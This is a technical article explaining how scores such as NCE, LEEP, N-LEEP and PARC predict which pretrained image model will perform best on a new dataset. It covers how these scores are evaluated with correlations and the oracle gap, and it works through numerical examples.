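# Choosing a pretrained model without target labels: NCE, PARC and label-free scores, and how well they predict accuracy

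## What the scores try to predict, and how they are judged

A pretrained model is a neural network that has already been trained, usually on a large public dataset, and released for reuse. Public collections hold hundreds or thousands of these models, and the best one varies from job to job. People ordinarily choose by testing the candidates on labeled examples, for which a person has written down the right answers, and keeping the model that makes the fewest mistakes. This often requires further training too. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed many scores that are quicker to compute. Each model gets one number, and the model with the highest number is chosen. Some of these scores still need labels for the new data, while others don't.

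Suppose an ecologist has ten thousand unlabelled camera-trap photographs and twenty downloaded models that can each name the animal in a picture. She can use only one. Each model is a checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights, and works in two stages. Most of the network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, called its features. The final layer (also called the head, or the classifying layer) turns the features into one raw number per class. The softmax function then converts the raw numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. If the raw numbers for deer, fox and badger are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

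The checkpoint's confidence in this photograph is 0.67, the probability of its top class. Its entropy, minus the sum of p log p over the classes, is 0.83, on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 1.10 for an even three-way split. Both numbers can be computed without knowing what is in the picture. Cross-entropy requires the label, because it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the *true* class. It is 0.41 if the animal is a deer and 2.41 if it is a badger. Training a classifier usually means making the average cross-entropy small, which is impossible to compute without labels. Without them, one can instead treat the model's own answer, "deer", as the truth, which is called a pseudo-label.

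### Direct accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy

Papers in this field use "accuracy" for two different quantities. If the checkpoints' classes already match the ecologist's species, she can run a checkpoint as it is. She then cares about direct accuracy, the share of her photographs that it classifies correctly without further training. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) work in this setting in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, and require the source data (from the checkpoint's original training) and the target data (the new dataset) to have the same classes.

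Now suppose that she wants to sort the animals by age instead. None of the twenty checkpoints has a class for "juvenile", so she can't measure their accuracy directly. She would have to label some photographs and fine-tune. Renggli, Susano Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, describe the usual procedure: replace the final layer with one that has the right classes, then train the whole network on the labelled target examples. The accuracy after this training is called fine-tuned accuracy, and measuring it takes a lot of computation. To measure it for 46 models on 19 tasks, Renggli and colleagues trained 8,740 networks, repeating each pairing five times at each of two learning rates.

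A variant of fine-tuning that needs less compute freezes the features and trains only the new final layer. *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* (Tran, Nguyen and Hassner, 2019) defines transferability using this variant, while *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) tests its score against both this variant and full fine-tuning. Both methods train on labelled target examples before accuracy is measured, and "fine-tuned accuracy" covers either one.

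A score can predict one of these quantities well and be useless for the other. A checkpoint that labels every fox as a badger and every badger as a fox has zero direct accuracy on those two species. Its predictions still separate them perfectly, and a new final layer would correct the labels, so its fine-tuned accuracy could be close to 100 per cent. NCE measures only how well the predicted class determines the true one, so it gives this checkpoint the highest possible value.

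Fine-tuned accuracy also depends on how much a network can still learn, which its current predictions do not show. In *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021) found that every existing score they tested correlated better with fine-tuned accuracy when they added a term for the network's depth. Direct accuracy involves no further learning, so there is no reason to expect this correction to help predict it.

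The two literatures also mostly go by different names. In their survey *Which Model to Transfer?*, which shares its title with the Renggli paper, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use "transferability estimation" only for predicting accuracy after training on the target task. Work on direct accuracy goes by names such as "out-of-distribution error prediction" and "unsupervised validation".

### What NCE and PARC stand for, and what they need

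NCE stands for negative conditional entropy. Readers often take it for negative cross-entropy, probably partly because of the paper that introduced the score. In it, Tran and colleagues assume a cross-entropy loss but abbreviate conditional entropy as "CE", which in most of machine learning means cross-entropy. Nguyen and colleagues spelled out the name a year later. Noise-contrastive estimation, which trains models to tell real data from noise, has the same initials but is unrelated to these scores.

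Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the true label once the checkpoint's predicted class is known. Cross-entropy on the target data, by contrast, would require the checkpoint's probability for the true class, which a checkpoint trained on other classes does not produce. NCE avoids this problem by counting how often each predicted class occurs with each true class, so it needs target labels. *Newer is not always better* (2021) states that the inputs to NCE are the labels that the source model assigns and the "actual target labels".

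PARC, or Pairwise Annotation Representation Comparison, needs true labels too. Bolya and colleagues derived it from an older method that compared a checkpoint's features with those of a second network, already trained on the target data. They replaced the second network with the labels, which are the "annotation" in the name. So the ecologist cannot compute NCE or PARC, the two best-known scores, as published. If she puts pseudo-labels into the formulas, she has a different score, and the published results don't measure how well it works.

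The table lists what the main scores require besides the checkpoint and the target images. It draws on the comparisons by Bolya et al., Deng et al., and Ding et al. "Training" means any fitting needed to compute the score, and "other models" means any network other than the checkpoint being tested.

| Score | Aims at | Target labels | Source labels | Classifying layer | Other models | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
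| NCE (match between predicted and true classes) | fine-tuned | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| LEEP (the same, with full probabilities) | fine-tuned | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| N-LEEP (LEEP with clusters of features in place of source classes) | fine-tuned | yes | no | no | no | fits a mixture of Gaussians |
| H-score (separation of the classes in the features) | fine-tuned | yes | no | no | no | no |
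| LogME (probability of the labels given the features) | fine-tuned | yes | no | no | no | fits a linear model |
| PARC (match between feature distances and label distances) | fine-tuned | yes | no | no | no | no |
| RSA and DDS (similarity to a network trained on the target) | fine-tuned | yes, to train that network | no | no | yes | one to three hours |
| RankMe (rank of the feature matrix) | fine-tuned | no | no | no | no | no |
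| Average confidence, entropy | direct | no | no | yes | no | no |
| ATC and DoC (confidence, calibrated on source data) | direct | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Nuclear norm (confidence and spread of predictions) | direct | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Agreement with other checkpoints | direct | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Tran and colleagues originally computed NCE from two sets of human labels on the same images, without a model. People choose checkpoints with the version in the table, which replaces the source labels with predicted classes.

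The column for the classifying layer lists a requirement that many recent checkpoints don't meet, because they come from self-supervised training, in which the network learns features from unlabelled data but no classes. For this reason, *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) rules out NCE-type scores for such checkpoints. The entry for agreement follows *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), which builds reference answers from several nominated checkpoints and then keeps the single checkpoint that best matches them, averaged over classes.

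The meaning of "label-free" varies across these papers. ATC and DoC use no target labels, but they need a labelled validation set from the source, which the ecologist may not have if she downloaded only the weights. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) also uses source labels and describes its method as target-label-free. It meets a stricter condition because it uses no target data, labelled or unlabelled, but this means it can't use any information in her ten thousand photographs.

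### Correlations and the oracle gap

To test a score, researchers measure every candidate's true accuracy and compare it with the score. Most papers report the comparison as a correlation, a number from -1 to 1, and four kinds are in common use.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points in a plot of accuracy against score follow a straight line. Bolya and colleagues use it because practitioners often trade accuracy for speed, and so care about more than the top candidate. But if the relation is curved, a score can rank every model correctly and still get a mediocre Pearson value. Spearman correlation avoids this problem by applying the same formula to the ranks of the scores and accuracies.

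Kendall's tau measures how often the score and the true accuracy agree about which of two checkpoints is better. It is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau treats a mistake between the two worst models the same as a mistake between the two best, and Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, object that practitioners care mostly about the best few.

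Weighted Kendall's tau addresses the objection by giving each pair a weight. If the checkpoints are ranked from best to worst, starting at 0, a pair with ranks r and s has weight 1/(r+1) + 1/(s+1), and the formula divides by the total weight. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), the source of this version, chooses these "hyperbolic" weights as a compromise, because logarithmic weights gave almost the same results as ordinary tau and quadratic weights gave results too different from it. SciPy, the standard Python library for scientific computing, uses hyperbolic weights by default. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) report in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* that weighted tau is now the prevailing measure for transferability scores.

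The ecologist will use only one checkpoint, so she wants to know her loss, which is the accuracy of the best checkpoint in the pool minus the accuracy of the one she picked. None of the four is this quantity. It is called the oracle gap, after an imaginary oracle who always picks the best checkpoint, though many papers call it regret.

Suppose four hypothetical checkpoints, A, B, C and D, have true accuracies of 90, 82, 80 and 72 per cent, and three scores rank them differently. For the Pearson correlation, each score takes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, from the checkpoint it ranks highest to the one it ranks lowest.

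| Score | Order, best first | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Weighted tau | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, D, C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0 points |
| Y | B, A, C, D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 8 points |
| Z | A, D, C, B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0 points |

X and Y each rank one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and three of the four correlations do not distinguish between them. X ranks the best checkpoint first, but Y's top choice is eight points less accurate. Choosing a checkpoint at random would lose nine points on average, so using Y gains only one point over chance, even though its tau of 0.67 looks respectable.

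Weighted tau does separate X from Y. The six pairs have a total weight of 6.25, of which the pair that Y gets wrong (A and B) accounts for 1.5 and the pair that X gets wrong (C and D) for 0.58. But weighting only partly solves the problem, because Y scores higher than Z on all four correlations and Z still leads to the better choice. Z's better choice is partly luck. The argument for correlations is that they use every candidate, while an oracle gap on one dataset depends on a single pick and is a poor guide to the next dataset. It is therefore sensible to average the gap over many datasets and report it next to the correlation.

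*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found this disagreement in real comparisons. It tested six methods for choosing among 43 vision-language models, which match images with text, on 22 tasks. When two methods were compared, the one with the better ranking failed to pick the better model 25.7 per cent of the time if rankings were judged by recall of the true top five, and 43.1 per cent of the time, close to chance, if they were judged by Kendall's tau within the top five. These methods use only text descriptions of the task, and tau is noisier over five models than over the whole pool, so the exact percentages may not apply to scores that use images, though the problem probably still occurs there.

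Small pools of models make correlations look better than they are. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.943 in every scenario where source labels had shaped the classifier. With six models, a ranking gets 0.943 if its only error is swapping two neighbours. The correlation is the same whether the swap is at the bottom, which doesn't affect the choice of model, or at the top, which leads to choosing the second-best model.

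Papers that report both kinds of measure are more useful. *NEX* (2026), a label-free score for variants of a language model, has a mean Pearson correlation of 0.778 and an average oracle gap of 2.67 points over 20 combinations of model family and benchmark. *ETran* (2023) reports both weighted tau and the probability that the best model is among the score's top k, which suits a user who can fine-tune a shortlist. Renggli and colleagues measure the gap after the shortlist has been fine-tuned. With a budget of two, the user fine-tunes two checkpoints and keeps the better one, and the gap is measured between that checkpoint and the oracle. *AgentSSL* (2026), a benchmark with a pool of 16,977 machine-learning programs over six datasets, measures selection by the accuracy of the chosen program, or equivalently its regret.

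An eight-point gap between the chosen model and the best one means more on some datasets than on others. Agostinelli and colleagues divide the accuracy of the chosen model by that of the best. For Y this gives 0.91, barely above the 0.90 that a random pick averages. Renggli and colleagues divide the gap by the chosen model's error rate. Y's choice errs on 18 per cent of examples, and the best model would remove 8 of those 18 points, so the relative regret is 0.44. Kwon and colleagues divide the gap by the spread of accuracies in the pool, after excluding unusually weak models, since one very weak model would otherwise make every choice look good. The plain gap in percentage points is the easiest to act on, provided it is reported with the pool's spread or the result of a random pick.

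Two complications affect every measure above. First, the "true" order depends partly on how performance is measured. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, ranked the same candidates by accuracy and by AUROC, a measure less sensitive to unequal class sizes, and got different reference rankings. A score could therefore be judged better or worse even if its values stayed the same. Second, a correct order gives little indication of how much the candidates differ in accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that on a dataset of pet photographs, a difference of 0.09 in LogME could correspond to an accuracy difference of 2.5 points or of 0.5. A user therefore can't judge from the score whether the top-scoring checkpoint is worth its extra running cost.

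### Many models, or many datasets

The ecologist has one dataset and twenty checkpoints to choose from. Much of the published evidence comes from the reverse problem, predicting which of many datasets a single model will do best on. Deng and colleagues call the ecologist's problem model-centric and the reverse dataset-centric. A score that works for one problem may not work for the other.

Bolya and colleagues found that a score can rank target datasets well for a fixed model but rank models poorly for a fixed dataset. When they held the model fixed and ranked datasets, NCE had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with fine-tuned accuracy. When they held the dataset fixed and ranked models of varied architecture and training data, the correlation was 0.02. LEEP's correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.11. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour baseline, which gives each image the label of the image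 with the most similar features, fell much less, from 0.79 to 0.61.

The original theory partly explains this. Tran and colleagues point out that conditional entropy is enough when the source task is fixed. With several source tasks, how well each model learned its own task also matters, and NCE leaves that out.

The design of the tests may be another part. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated LEEP on 200 target tasks, which they made by drawing between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy generally falls as the number of classes grows, and the paper notes that LEEP scores tend to fall too. The number of classes alone would probably have correlated well with accuracy in that experiment, but it could not help the ecologist choose among the twenty checkpoints because it is the same for all of them.

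Rankings are also less reliable when the accuracies are close together. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) tried to rank domains of text by how accurate a model would be on each. The better predictors reached average correlations above 0.62 where accuracies varied widely, but the rankings became unreliable on Amazon data, where accuracies clustered around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.015. Similarly, if the accuracies of all twenty checkpoints lie within two points of each other, they will be hard to rank with any score, but the ecologist will lose at most two points of accuracy by choosing the wrong one.

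## Predicting transfer from the match between old and new classes: NCE and LEEP

Tran and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition network that can tell thousands of celebrities apart. Suppose it is reused to sort faces into men and women. Photographs of one person nearly always get the same label, so a network that can identify the person has almost nothing left to learn. Smiling is harder, because the same person smiles in some photographs and not in others. In general, transfer should be easy if a model's old classes nearly determine the new labels, and NCE measures how close they come to doing so.

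### Counting matches

To compute NCE, the ecologist runs the checkpoint on each photograph she has labelled and notes its top class. For photograph i, call the top class z_i and the true label y_i. P(y | z) is the share of photographs with true label y among those that the checkpoint put in class z. The score is the average logarithm of this share over her n photographs:

NCE = (1/n) Σ log P(y_i | z_i)

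Photographs with the same pair of y and z contribute the same term, so she can group them. The formula becomes Σ P(y, z) log P(y | z), summed over pairs, where P(y, z) is the fraction of all photographs with that pair. This is the negative of the conditional entropy of y given z.

NCE can't exceed 0, because the logarithm of a share is never positive. It equals 0 only if each predicted class contains a single true label. It can't fall below −H(Y), where H(Y) is the entropy of the true labels, because knowing the predicted class can't, on average, make the true label more uncertain. It equals −H(Y) when every predicted class has the same mix of true labels as the whole set.

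Suppose she has labelled ten photographs by age. Two checkpoints sort them into "deer" and "dog", and neither checkpoint has a class for age.

| Prediction | Adults | Juveniles |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A, "deer" | 4 | 1 |
| Checkpoint A, "dog" | 1 | 4 |
| Checkpoint B, "deer" | 3 | 2 |
| Checkpoint B, "dog" | 2 | 3 |

For A, eight photographs have a share of 0.8 and two have a share of 0.2, so NCE is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. For B, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the same calculation gives −0.67. The lowest possible value here is log 0.5, or −0.69, so B's classes provide almost no information about age.

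### What the theorem guarantees

Tran and colleagues also proved a link between this number and how well a reused network can fit the new labels. Freeze the network's features and build a crude classifier for the new task: multiply the network's probability for each old class by P(y | z), and add up the products. For any image, this sum is at least as large as the one product that belongs to the image's own old class. The logarithm of that product splits into two parts. Averaged over all images, one part is NCE and the other is the network's average log-probability for the old labels. The best new final layer fits the training labels at least as well as the crude classifier does, provided that the crude classifier is among the options. Therefore

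fit to the new labels ≥ fit to the old labels + NCE,

where "fit" means the average log-probability of the correct label.

The proof assumes that the same images carry both old and new labels and that training finds the best possible weights. It covers only the training images. The bound is also one-sided, so a low NCE doesn't mean that transfer will fail. The features may contain information about age that the old classes discard. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022) call the bound loose in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, because a classifier this crude generally performs badly.

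### The first experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the idea on 437 tasks from three datasets of faces, animals and birds. Each task is to predict one attribute, such as whether a face has a moustache. They trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on one attribute, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of the other attributes in the dataset. Conditional entropy correlated significantly with test error in every case they report.

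They then reused a face-recognition network for 40 attributes. Conditional entropy was lowest for "male", at 0.017, and the reused network was 99.2 per cent accurate, compared with 98.5 per cent for a network trained on that attribute alone. The entropy was highest for "mouth open", at 0.551, where the reused network reached 90.1 per cent and the dedicated network reached 94.3 per cent. The counting took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

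Part of the correlation probably arises because rare attributes have both high NCE and high accuracy, whatever the source task. Conditional entropy can't exceed the entropy of the labels, which is low for rare attributes. About 2 per cent of the faces are bald, for example, so the label entropy is only 0.107 and NCE must be close to 0. A model that always answers "not bald" is also right about 98 per cent of the time. Four of the five attributes with the lowest conditional entropy were rare in this way, and Tran and colleagues found that label entropy alone correlated significantly with error in all three datasets. "Male" is better evidence for NCE, because the identities almost determined the labels even though the label entropy was 0.679, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two classes.

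### Perfect scores by accident

The counts are reliable only if each predicted class contains many photographs. Suppose a third checkpoint puts each of the ecologist's ten photographs in a different class. Every share is then one out of one, so every logarithm is 0 and NCE takes its maximum value, as it would even if she had assigned the labels at random.

NCE can also be misleading in milder cases. If each predicted class contains two photographs and the labels are assigned by coin toss, the two labels agree half the time, and NCE averages −0.35. This is higher than the −0.50 of checkpoint A, whose predictions were actually related to age.

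This matters in practice because ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most vision checkpoints of the time, has 1,000 classes, and the species collection iNaturalist has more than 8,000. If the ecologist labels only 200 photographs, NCE favors checkpoints with many classes. Having few classes also limits how high a checkpoint can score. If the new task has 100 equally common classes and the checkpoint has ten, NCE can't exceed log 10 − log 100, or −2.30, even if the features separate the new classes perfectly.

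*PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attributes the small-sample problem in LEEP, NCE's successor, to using the same examples for both the table of shares and the score, which makes the score behave like error on training data. PACTran's own scores add a penalty for moving far from a prior guess. A simpler remedy would be to build the table from half of the labelled photographs and score the other half, with some smoothing so that a pair missing from the first half doesn't produce the logarithm of zero.

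### LEEP: keeping all the probabilities

NCE uses only the top class, so a photograph that is "deer" with probability 0.51 counts the same as one with probability 0.99. LEEP, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses the full list of probabilities:

1. Run the checkpoint on every labelled target image and keep its probability for each old class.
2. Build the table P(y | z) from fractional counts. A juvenile that is "deer" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3 adds 0.7 to one cell of the juvenile column and 0.3 to the other. Then divide each row by its total.
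3. For each image, multiply the probability of each old class by the table's entry for the image's true label, add up the products and take the logarithm. LEEP is the average over all images.

Writing p_i(z) for the checkpoint's probability for old class z on image i, this is

LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log Σ_z P(y_i | z) p_i(z)

The inner sum is the crude classifier from the NCE proof, but with fractional counts. The best new final layer again fits the training labels at least as well as this classifier, so LEEP is a lower bound on that layer's fit.

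LEEP can be lower than NCE, although Ding, Chen and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that LEEP is at least NCE plus the average log-probability of the top class, which is negative. They argue that the inner sum can't be smaller than its term for the top class. That works if both scores use the same table, but NCE's table counts whole images and LEEP's counts fractions, so even this weaker claim can fail.

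An example with two images shows that LEEP can fall below its claimed minimum. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 for the first image and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, and the images have different true labels. NCE is 0, so the claimed minimum for LEEP is log 0.6, or −0.51, but LEEP is −0.65.

LEEP can also be higher than NCE. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one image and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other, both images have the same top class, and NCE is at its minimum of −0.69. LEEP is −0.58 because it uses the full probabilities, which differ between the images. The two scores are equal when every prediction is completely certain.

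LEEP also reduces the small-sample problem in the first of these examples, where NCE gives a perfect score by chance and LEEP stays near its lowest value. But this protection shrinks as the predictions become more confident, and image classifiers are often overconfident.

### LEEP against NCE in 23 settings

Nguyen and colleagues compared LEEP, NCE and H-score in 23 settings. For each setting, they fixed one source network, built many target tasks from CIFAR-100 or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), and correlated the scores with performance after transfer. LEEP had a higher Pearson correlation than NCE in 19 settings, an equal one in two and a lower one in two. The median advantage was 0.02, and the advantage exceeded 0.1 in only two settings.

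LEEP beat H-score in 16 settings. In 11 of them H-score had no significant correlation, but this was probably a numerical failure, because H-score requires the covariance of the features, and in those settings the network had 512 features while the datasets had at most 360 images. *Newer is not always better* found that a more stable covariance estimate made H-score competitive on small datasets.

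LEEP and NCE had their highest correlations, above 0.94, in the four settings where the number of target classes varied. That variation probably inflated the correlations. In the other 19 settings, where the number of classes was constant and the datasets were much smaller, LEEP's correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.86 and NCE's from 0.26 to 0.85. Because the settings differed in both class variation and dataset size, these results don't show which difference caused the drop.

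*Newer is not always better* tried to remove the effect of the number of classes by replacing accuracy with "relative accuracy", the gain over random guessing divided by the accuracy of random guessing. The correlations of NCE and LEEP then fell to −0.95. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because relative accuracy has the opposite bias. With C classes, it equals C times accuracy, minus 1, so an accuracy of 60 per cent on 100 classes gives 59, while a perfect result on two classes gives 1.

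The same paper's tests with a fixed number of classes are more informative. Across ten settings, NCE's correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 and LEEP's from 0.44 to 0.82, so both scores reflect more than the number of classes.

The paper also proposes a normalised score, 1 + NCE/H(Y), which uses the two bounds to put NCE on a scale from 0 to 1. This may help someone compare target datasets, but it can't help the ecologist choose a checkpoint, because H(Y) is the same for all of them, so normalising doesn't change their order.

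### Results for choosing a checkpoint

Nguyen and colleagues tested once whether the scores could help choose among pretrained networks, using nine ImageNet networks and CIFAR-100 as the target. LEEP predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the final layer, but none of the scores did when they fine-tuned the whole network. *Newer is not always better* reported better results with its own set of nine ImageNet networks. NCE's correlation with accuracy was 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10 when only the final layer was retrained, and 0.97 on CIFAR-100 when several layers were retrained.

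Huang and colleagues ran the largest set of these comparisons while testing TransRate, a rival score. They used three pools of checkpoints. The first had seven ImageNet networks of different architectures, and the second added six more. The third had up to eleven ResNet-18 networks, each trained on a different dataset. The table gives Pearson correlations with fine-tuned accuracy for the eight target datasets used with all three pools.

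| Target dataset | NCE, 7 architectures | NCE, 13 architectures | LEEP, 13 architectures | NCE, different source data | LEEP, different source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.56 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Aircraft | −0.47 | −0.50 | 0.73 | −0.82 | −0.57 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
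| Cars | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.63 | −0.13 |
| Pets | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

With seven ImageNet networks, NCE's correlation was 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and −0.56 on Fashion-MNIST. With different source datasets, it was 0.38 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Fashion-MNIST. So a good result on one dataset doesn't predict a good result on the same dataset with other checkpoints.

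Among ImageNet networks, NCE tended to do well on targets whose classes resemble ImageNet's. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, which helps with Pets, but only a few aircraft classes, such as "airliner" and "warplane". The top class therefore gives little information about which of 100 aircraft types is in a picture. LEEP did much better than NCE on Aircraft with 13 architectures, perhaps because the smaller probabilities hold information that the top class lacks.

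Neither score did well when the source datasets differed. I would expect the number of old classes to hurt the scores most here, since it ranged from a few dozen to 1,000. The weak results also fit the near-zero correlation Bolya and colleagues found for NCE in a mixed pool.

The *LogME* paper (2021) compares another rival score with LEEP and NCE, but the comparison isn't reliable evidence until someone checks it against corrected figures. According to a notice in the README of LogME's code repository, hosted by the account "thuml", the paper's LEEP and NCE figures came from "historical code with bugs". The repository now includes new code for both scores, and the notice links to recalculated results, but it doesn't state how large the errors were or which score they favoured. Any later paper that copied the original figures has the same problem.

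### Checkpoints that have no old classes

Neither NCE nor LEEP can score a self-supervised checkpoint, because it has no old classes to match with the new labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggested applying softmax directly to the features, as if each feature were a class, but left this to future work.

*Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2020) proposed N-LEEP, where the N stands for the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The method computes the features of the target images and compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, with five clusters for each target class. Each image's probabilities of belonging to these clusters replace its probabilities for the old classes, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for LEEP.

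N-LEEP was tested on four target datasets. The first pool contained 16 networks, many of them self-supervised or taken from image generators, and LEEP couldn't score it. N-LEEP's scores had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.84 with fine-tuned accuracy and ranked the best checkpoint first on three of the four datasets. In a pool of 12 checkpoints saved at different stages of training, the correlation was 0.73 for N-LEEP and 0.50 for LEEP.

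The result for 13 different architectures was less clear. N-LEEP again had the higher correlation, 0.67 against 0.43, and each score ranked the best checkpoint first on one dataset. But LEEP had the best checkpoint in its top three on three datasets, and N-LEEP on only one. N-LEEP's first choice still had on average 99.7 per cent of the best checkpoint's accuracy, compared with 97.4 per cent for LEEP's. With only four datasets, these differences could easily be due to chance.

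Li and colleagues conjecture that N-LEEP does better because fitting its probabilities to the target images makes them less overconfident. N-LEEP still has the small-sample problem. With 50 labelled images per class, each cluster has ten images on average, but with five per class it has only one, and the score could then be close to perfect for any labels.

Unlike NCE, N-LEEP does not use the old classes, even when a checkpoint has them. Its score depends on whether images with the same label lie close together in feature space.

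## Predicting transfer from distances between examples: PARC

PARC also depends on which images lie close together, but it compares pairs of images rather than sorting them into clusters. A good checkpoint should give similar features to two photographs that share a label and very different features to two that don't. Bolya and colleagues score a checkpoint by how closely its features follow this rule over all pairs of labelled photographs.

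The argument for the rule is that fine-tuning has less to change when the features already separate the new classes. Because the rule doesn't use the pretraining classes, PARC can also score self-supervised checkpoints and networks trained for other tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects.

### A method from neuroscience

PARC is a modified form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare brains with computer models. Brain scans and neural networks produce different kinds of numbers that can't be matched directly, so RSA compares distances instead (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). It measures how much the brain's response differs between each pair of pictures, does the same for the model, and checks whether the two sets of distances have a similar order.

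In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, Dwivedi and Roig (2019) used RSA to choose among checkpoints. Their candidates came from Taskonomy, a collection of networks trained on the same indoor photographs for different tasks, such as finding edges or recognising objects. For a new task, they trained a small network on labelled examples. In this network and in each candidate, they measured the distance between two images as 1 minus the Pearson correlation of their features. A candidate's score was the Spearman correlation between its distances and the small network's.

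RSA's first choice was the best candidate for 7 of 17 Taskonomy tasks and one of the best five for 16. It also needed few images, as any number above 400 gave almost the same ranking as 2,000. When tested on marking out objects in everyday photographs, RSA separated good candidates from bad ones but not the good ones from each other. Four networks near the top of its ranking scored between 0.649 and 0.653 on the usual measure of overlap with the correct regions. Two low-ranked networks scored 0.59, below the 0.61 of a network that started from random weights.

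RSA's drawback is that it requires training an extra network on the target data. Dwivedi and Roig found that a small network was enough, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with that of a larger one. But their candidates all used the same architecture to compute features. Bolya and colleagues tested RSA on candidates with four architectures and found that the results depended heavily on the extra network's architecture. They multiply correlations by 100, and on this scale RSA's average correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 57.3 when the extra network was a ResNet-50, 35.8 when it was a GoogLeNet and −1.4 when it was an AlexNet, the oldest and shallowest of the four. The ResNet-50 took three hours to train on a fast graphics processor.

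### Putting labels in the network's place

Bolya and colleagues removed the extra network and used the true labels instead. To compute PARC, the ecologist would take these steps:

1. Choose up to 500 labelled photographs, with at least two from each class. If there are too many classes for that, leave some out at random.
2. Run the checkpoint on each photograph and keep the features.
3. Shorten each photograph's features to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
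4. For each pair of photographs, calculate the feature distance: 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two lists of 32 numbers.
5. Write each label as a list with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 everywhere else. Calculate the distance between each pair of labels in the same way.
6. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the feature distances and the label distances. This is the PARC score.

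Only steps 1 and 5 use labels, so pseudo-labels would have to go there. With 500 photographs there are 124,750 pairs, and the calculation takes about a tenth of a second per checkpoint. Running the networks takes much longer. *Pre-Trained Model Recommendation for Downstream Fine-tuning* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the whole benchmark on ordinary processors, and extracting the features took over an hour in total.

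The labels contain less information than the network they replace. With C classes, the distance in step 5 is 0 for two photographs with the same label and C/(C − 1) for any two with different labels. A fox is therefore as far from a wolf as from a beetle, while a trained network would probably place it nearer the wolf. Dwivedi and Roig had already tried grouping tasks by similarity with labels in place of features, and the groups reflected the format of the labels instead of the type of task. This result doesn't count directly against PARC, because PARC compares labels with features instead of with other labels, but PARC loses the same kind of detail.

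### An example with four photographs

Suppose the ecologist has photographs of two adults and two juveniles, and a checkpoint separates the ages perfectly. Tied distances each get the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Feature distance | Rank | Label distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 1, adult 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Juvenile 1, juvenile 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Adult 1, juvenile 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
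| Adult 1, juvenile 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Adult 2, juvenile 1 | 1.1 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Adult 2, juvenile 2 | 1.2 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |

Both columns of ranks have a mean of 3.5. The squared deviations add up to 17.5 for the features and 12 for the labels, and the products of the deviations add up to 12. The PARC score is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, 12/√(17.5 × 12), or 0.83. It can't reach 1 because the label ranks are tied and the feature ranks aren't.

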